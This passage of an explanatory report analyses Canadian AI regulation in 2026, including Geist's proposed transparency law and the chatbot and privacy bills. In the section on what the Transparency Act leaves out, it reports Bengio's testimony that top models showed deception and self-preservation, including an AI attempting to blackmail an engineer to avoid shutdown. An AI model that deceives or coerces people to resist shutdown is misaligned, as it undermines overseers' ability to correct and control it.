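Geist's other privacy argument is about foreign governments. Ottawa has promoted data centres in Canada as a way to protect "data sovereignty". Geist says the servers "could be in Gatineau", across the river from Parliament, and their location would make no difference if Canadian privacy law did not apply to the data. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever the companies store it.

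Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative MP, complained at the hearing that $240 million had gone indirectly to CoreWeave, an American company, for a Canadian data centre that the Canadian firm eStruxture could have built. Geist replied that almost any company big enough to keep the data secure will have American connections, and that even Bell and Telus, which are Canadian, could not guarantee sovereignty without a stronger privacy law.

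This is a good argument against relying on buildings, but a Canadian statute has limits too. It can forbid a company to hand over data and fine it for doing so, but it can't cancel an American court order, so the company would have to decide which country's law to break. Large fines could influence that choice if the company believed Canada would impose them. Bengio suggested building a network of technology companies from countries outside the United States, which could eventually avoid the conflict. Bennett wanted stronger privacy law and some requirement to keep data in Canada.

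### What the Transparency Act would leave out

Bengio testified in the same hour as Geist, and most of his evidence was about dangers that Geist's proposal does not address. He told MPs that experiments had found deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in all the top models, including an attempt by one AI to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. He cited a poll in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. He also said companies cannot mathematically guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

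Bengio asked for rules requiring companies to be open about how they manage risk and to show, through that process, that a system will not cause harms scientists can anticipate. He compared this with what society already expects of people who build bridges and planes.

Geist's Act could easily include the first rule. His March version covered "AI corporate policies", which could include a developer's plan for preventing catastrophes, though in April he narrowed this to policies on user safety. The second rule would be a much bigger change. Under Geist's Act, a company could publish a poor safety plan and release a dangerous model the next day without breaking the law. Bengio's rule would be difficult to administer, because nobody yet has a reliable way to show that the most advanced models are safe. But it would at least allow a regulator to demand a serious estimate of the risks, which Geist's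 Act would not require.

Bennett's complaint concerned more ordinary uses of AI. He found it "very difficult to envisage a future for Canada without an overarching statutory framework", and called for a ban on the most manipulative systems, compulsory assessments of high-risk ones, and redress for people harmed by automated decisions. ICLMG (2026), a civil liberties coalition, also wanted bans and high-risk duties modelled on the EU AI Act, and would let Cabinet add categories later by regulation. That design would avoid AIDA's vagueness about which systems the law covered.

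If a bank's AI system rejected someone's loan application, the Transparency Act might let her find out which novels the underlying model was trained on, but not why the bank turned her down or how to appeal. Geist would say that other laws protect her, and he told MPs that existing laws apply to AI. Human rights law forbids a bank to discriminate whether or not it uses software, but she would first need some reason to suspect discrimination. Geist also wants privacy reform to provide some of this protection, yet in his September submission he expected Bill C-36 to do little for transparency in automated decisions before at least 2030.

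Government use of AI is another gap. Under the third duty, the public would learn how often the police ask AI companies for information about users, but not which AI tools the police use or how well those tools work. Geist had listed police use of AI among the weaknesses of the government's strategy in June.

He has also said little about enforcement. He did not name a regulator for the Act or a penalty for breaking it in his March or April statement, although he objected to AIDA partly because it lacked an independent enforcer. OpenAI's resistance to the British Columbia order suggests that a duty to publish would not be enough without enforcement.

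### The federal consultation

The government asked for views on AI transparency from July 23 to September 23, 2026, according to ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026). In the Government of Canada's announcement (2026), Solomon said the consultation would give Canadians a voice in shaping "practical and effective transparency measures".

The discussion paper covered five subjects: AI-generated content, interactions with AI, information about AI systems, serious incidents, and AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). It overlapped only partly with Geist's proposal. The paper discussed training data at some length and described California's rules on safety frameworks. Police demands for user data were not among its five subjects, though it invited comments on other issues.

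The paper raised a problem for any law that requires companies to disclose incidents. A company that reports a failure creates a record that others can use to sue it, so it has a strong incentive to keep quiet. Aviation handles this with a voluntary, confidential reporting system that protects people who report from most liability. A similar system might reveal more about cases like the June 2025 ban, where a company has seen a warning but no one has yet been harmed. However, the public would see less of what was reported, and Geist's whole case depends on public trust.

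CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026) reported that the Canadian Bar Association, another respondent, recommended an approach proportionate to risk and opposed labelling every use of AI. Geist's three duties do not vary with risk, so a small company with a harmless chatbot might have to document its training data as thoroughly as OpenAI unless Parliament added a size threshold like those in the American state laws.

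ISED had said from the start that the consultation would help decide "whether further action is needed." By early December 2026 the government had not announced an outcome or introduced a transparency bill.

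## How does Geist judge the bills the government introduced in 2026?

In June 2026 the government divided the subjects Bill C-27 had covered between two new bills but did not include a general AI law. It introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10. That bill succeeds Bill C-63, the online harms bill that died alongside Bill C-27, and adds rules for AI chatbots. Bill C-36 followed on June 15 and would replace the private-sector privacy law. Gowling WLG pointed out in *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* that Bill C-36 has no AI statute like AIDA.

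Much of what AIDA would have done is therefore missing. If a bank's loan software had counted as high-impact, AIDA would have required companies to look for biased output and reduce it. Bill C-36 instead gives the loan applicant some rights after the software has made its decision.

Geist likes parts of both bills but supports neither as written. He objects, as he did with AIDA, that the government wants Parliament to pass a law and will fill in the content later.

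### What chatbots would have to do

Bill C-34 would make companies reduce the risk of their chatbots communicating harmful content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open and lets them talk to a person.

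Companies would also have to reduce the risk that a chatbot:

- poses as a human being, or as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional;
- manipulates users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people or from reality;
- encourages self-harm, suicide or violence.

In *Everything All At Once*, his first post on the bill, Geist called these duties reasonable and compared them with laws in California and New York. He described the rule on interrupting conversations as the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge. The rule applies when a user expresses an intention, however vague the plan, which is a much lower threshold than the one OpenAI used in 2025 for calling the police. It also covers how a chatbot responds to someone in crisis, which Geist's own AI Transparency Act does not.

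The rule can work only if software checks what users type, and the software will make mistakes. It might refer a novelist drafting a killer's confession to a crisis line. That would be annoying, but a mistaken police visit would be far worse, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for crisis referrals and a higher one for reports to the police.

### Which chatbots the bill covers

Geist objects to the bill's scope. Its definition of a chatbot service includes an AI system that is "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship over several interactions or sessions. The relationship could resemble friendship, romance or therapy.

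Geist concluded that every general-purpose assistant with memory across sessions would meet the test, including Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT would meet it even for an accountant who uses it only to fix spreadsheets, because it remembers earlier sessions and can simulate a friendship if someone wants it to. A test based on a product's purpose would instead cover apps that companies sell as companions.

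Cabinet could exclude some systems by regulation, but only those that *exclusively* serve a purpose it names. An airline's booking assistant might qualify, but ChatGPT probably could not because it has no single purpose.

Geist is right that the definition is very broad, but a narrower one could have missed the product that prompted the rule. Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a companion. People confide in general assistants too, and a company that built one is well placed to add a crisis referral. The breadth is harder to defend for small companies, which would have to wait for cabinet to set the user threshold for the duties.

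### Do chatbots belong in an online harms law?

The government had heard the opposite advice after the shooting. On February 24, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote to Solomon and to Marc Miller, the culture minister. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), they argued that chatbots carry many of the same risks as social media with even less transparency. They wanted companies to assess those risks, publish plans for reducing them and design their products with children in mind, and they wanted a regulator that could punish companies that failed to do so. They wrote that Solomon would not have needed to summon OpenAI to learn how it handled dangerous conversations if Canada had already had such a regulator.

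Geist (2026) replied to the general idea about a week later in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. He pointed out that Bill C-63 dealt with posts that could spread to a large audience. It exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception for child sexual abuse material, did not require companies to search for harmful content. A chatbot conversation has no audience and is more like a private message. Geist feared that finding dangerous users would mean monitoring these conversations, reviving a surveillance plan that the government had proposed in 2021 and dropped after heavy criticism.

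This objection is strong against a duty to find and report dangerous users, but Owen and Hayes also opposed starting with that duty. They warned that mandatory reporting would require surveillance on a scale that fits badly with the Charter of Rights and would help only once harm was close. Most of their proposals concern how companies design and test chatbots, which companies can do without reading more of their users' conversations.

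Geist's point about audiences is a reason to give chatbots their own duties, but it does not require a separate statute. Bill C-34 includes rules written for chatbots.

Owen and Hayes got most of what they wanted, including the regulator. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor on the government's advisory panel, had also argued for covering chatbots, according to rdnewsNOW's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026). But the bill also adopts Geist's position on the police, as it does not require companies to report users. Instead, companies' published safety plans must disclose the criteria and processes, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify the police, as well as how many times they did so and in what circumstances. After five years, a review would consider whether to make reporting compulsory.

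This is close to the first duty in Geist's proposed AI Transparency Act. It also covers referrals that a company makes on its own initiative, which his later wording could miss. But it does not replace the annual reports he proposes on what governments and police demand from companies.

The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could also issue guidelines on notifying the police, after consulting the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner. These might make companies' thresholds for reporting more similar, even without a legal duty to do so.

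The government also rejected a ban on chatbots for children. Manitoba's premier had promised such a ban in his province, and Geist considered it even worse than a social media ban. Chatbots could still be subject to age checks, because any regulated service with reasonable grounds to suspect that it provides access to pornography would have to verify or estimate its users' ages.

### Fifty decisions for later

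The day after the government tabled Bill C-34, Geist (2026), in *The Law to Be Named Later*, counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves until after Parliament has voted. Cabinet would make 19 of them and the Commission 31. The law would not apply to any chatbot or social media platform until cabinet sets the user-number thresholds. The Commission could later add to the list of harmful chatbot behaviours, and cabinet would choose when the law takes effect.

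The total is a rough measure because Geist counted each of the Commission's 31 regulation-making powers as a key decision, and some surely matter much less than others. But Maanit Zemel, an internet lawyer in Toronto, agrees with him about the problem, and said in Canadian Lawyer's *Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids* that the bill has "fragments of a plan to maybe do something in the future". Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, was more positive about the chatbot rules but told CKOM that their effectiveness depends on the details.

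During the House debate in October, one MP defended the approach by saying a bill that settled everything would run to 1,500 pages. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, called this implausible. Parliament would not have to settle everything. It could write a user threshold into the Act, much as New York's law on advanced AI names a revenue threshold, and let cabinet adjust it.

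The objection is weaker here than it was against AIDA, because companies can guess whether the law will apply to them. OpenAI can be fairly sure from Bill C-34 that cabinet will include ChatGPT, and it already knows what ChatGPT would have to do when a user threatens violence. The power to add harmful behaviours is also useful, since nobody in 2022 was writing rules about emotional attachment to chatbots. Geist himself has warned against locking in AI rules that may soon be out of date.

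His complaint about bundling has held up better. In 2023 he said that Bill C-27 forced expert witnesses to choose between privacy and AI. On December 1, 2026, he had to make a similar choice at the House heritage committee. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) told MPs that the bill was a strong foundation, then focused his opening statement on the under-16 social media ban, the many undecided questions and online hate rather than on the chatbot duties.

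The ban may also slow the chatbot rules after the bill passes. The same new Commission would have to judge age-verification methods and decide which platforms to exempt while it writes the rules for AI. Geist would have preferred a narrower bill that could pass quickly. He wants MPs to remove the ban, or at least to apply age limits only to platforms that don't meet safety standards set out in the Act.

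### Automated decisions under Bill C-36

Bill C-36 covers the applicant the bank's software turned down. Its definition of an "automated decision system" includes technology that assists human judgment as well as technology that replaces it, according to the law firm Blaney McMurtry (2026). The bank therefore could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended.

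If a decision had a legal or similarly significant effect, the applicant could ask for an explanation of the decision and for a human to review it. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, Geist (2026) identified the right to human review as new, whereas the rules on algorithmic transparency had appeared in earlier bills. Bennett Jones, another law firm, advised companies to be ready to explain what their tools do and what personal information they use.

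He also welcomed a broader definition of personal information, which would include what an organisation infers about someone. Privacy law would then apply to a company's guess that a customer is pregnant as well as to her purchase records. This partly meets Geist's demand for closer scrutiny of what AI systems produce.

These rights are limited because an explanation of one refusal will not show whether the bank's software rejects women or immigrants more often than other applicants with similar finances. Someone has to compare many decisions to find that out, and AIDA's duty to look for biased output would have been more useful for that.

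Geist is more concerned about when any of this would start. The new privacy rules cannot take effect until the Commission is ready to enforce them, and the Commission depends on Bill C-34. In June he allowed a year for Parliament to pass Bill C-36, 18 months for the regulations needed to establish the Commission, and at least two more years for the Commission to develop privacy expertise. That adds up to the end of 2030, and the current law would stay in place until then. This delay is why he expected so little of the bill in his September submission.

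The last two years are the least certain part of his estimate, because a regulator can hire experienced staff before it opens. Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that the government expected the regulator to need 12 to 18 months or more to get started. If Parliament passed both bills by mid-2027 and the privacy side were ready as quickly, the new rights could take effect around the end of 2028.

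Geist thinks a separate privacy bill, enforced by the existing Commissioner, could have been in operation within about a year. That is optimistic given how slowly Bill C-27 moved, although this government, unlike Trudeau's, has a majority. Even if his alternative took twice as long as he thinks, it would probably be faster than building a new regulator.

### Who should enforce privacy law?

Geist's main objection to Bill C-36 is that it takes oversight of private-sector privacy away from the Privacy Commissioner. The Commissioner would oversee only the privacy law covering the federal government. Companies would answer to the Digital Safety Commission, a five-member body appointed by cabinet, which the bill would rename the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Cabinet would choose one of the five members to lead on privacy.

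In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, Geist called moving private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to the body that also polices online harms a serious loss of independence. Both houses of Parliament approve the Commissioner, who reports directly to them. Geist knew of no other democracy that gives both jobs to one body. The United Kingdom and Australia have separate regulators that cooperate on shared problems such as age checks, and EU law requires an independent data protection authority in every member state. He worried that the change could endanger the EU's finding that Canadian law protects personal data adequately. He also thought a change this big needed extended public consultation, as he had said about AIDA.

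The design also drops Bill C-27's contested privacy tribunal. The Commission itself would investigate a company, set the penalty and hear the company's request for a review. The member who set the penalty could not sit on the review, but colleagues from the same division could. This avoids the old argument about a tribunal, but the Commission would be reviewing its own decisions.

In July, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault defended the new model in *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* (2026). It conceded that the new privacy commissioner would be less independent, with no fixed term and a minister who could direct some of the work. But it argued that a regulator needs independence from government mainly when it investigates government, and the existing Privacy Commissioner would keep that job. It also saw practical benefits. For example, a complaint about a social platform's use of children's data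 may raise questions of privacy, safety and age verification, which one regulator could answer together.

The argument for a single regulator is reasonable, though the British and Australian arrangements suggest that separate ones can cooperate. The argument about independence is less convincing, because investigations of companies sometimes involve the government too. One of McCarthy Tétrault's own examples is the investigation of Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of facial images and offered its service to Canadian police. The firm also expects enforcement to become more closely connected to wider economic policy, and a regulator that answers to a minister will find it harder to ignore American threats of trade retaliation.

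Solomon has emphasised the regulator's power more than its independence. In September he promised "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines", according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). This would be an improvement, because the current Privacy Commissioner cannot issue binding orders or fine companies under the private-sector law. But Parliament could give the same powers to the existing Commissioner, so Solomon's defence doesn't show why Canada needs a different regulator.

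The penalties are also smaller than they sound. Under both bills, the Commission could impose up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. Only a company with at least about $67 billion in annual revenue could face a single penalty of $2 billion. Geist noticed that the government had lowered the maximum percentage for online harms from 6% in Bill C-63 to 3%. The top fine for an offence fell from 8% of revenue or $25 million to 5% or $20 million. He suspected that the government was trying to avoid another trade fight with Washington.

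### Bill C-22 and the promise of privacy

Bill C-36 would recognise privacy as a fundamental right. Geist says the government contradicts that promise with Bill C-22, its lawful access bill, which would give police and security agencies more ways to obtain digital information. His main example is a rule that would make companies retain metadata, the records of who communicated with whom, when and from where.

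The bills work against each other. Under Bill C-36, customers could ask a company to delete their information, while under the other bill the government could order the company to keep some of it. The bills do not conflict in a strict legal sense, because Bill C-36 limits what companies may do for their own purposes.

*The Two Weeks That Reshaped Canada's Digital Policy*, Geist's Globe and Mail essay from that June, placed all three bills in a longer history of Liberal digital policy, which he divided into three phases. The government first welcomed technology companies and regulated them lightly. It then tried to make them pay for Canadian news and culture. In the third phase, under Carney, it has retreated from those payments while concentrating power in ministers and a new regulator, and it has sold the changes as a way to protect children.

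Geist sees Bills C-34 and C-36 as one problem because both depend on the same Commission, which has not yet been set up. However, the break between the phases is less clean than he makes it, since by his own account the platform rules in Bill C-34 are largely unchanged from those in Bill C-63, which belongs to his second phase.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Bill C-22 is the closest to becoming law. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed it 58 to 6 on December 3 and sent it back to the House of Commons with amendments. The government opposed the most important amendment, which would require ministers to be satisfied that each obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate.

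Bill C-34 is still at the heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that one day of public testimony remained and that MPs would turn to amendments in the new year. Miller has said he is open to changes, and because the government has a majority, he will largely decide which ones pass. Laidlaw has asked MPs to delay the age ban until the Commission can review platforms' safety plans, and to list in the Act what those plans must cover, including addictive design. Her second proposal would address part of Geist's complaint about missing content.

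Bill C-36 has made little progress. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* still listed it at second reading in August, and there were no reports of it advancing further by early December. Geist's estimate of 2030 assumed that Parliament would pass the bill by about June 2027.
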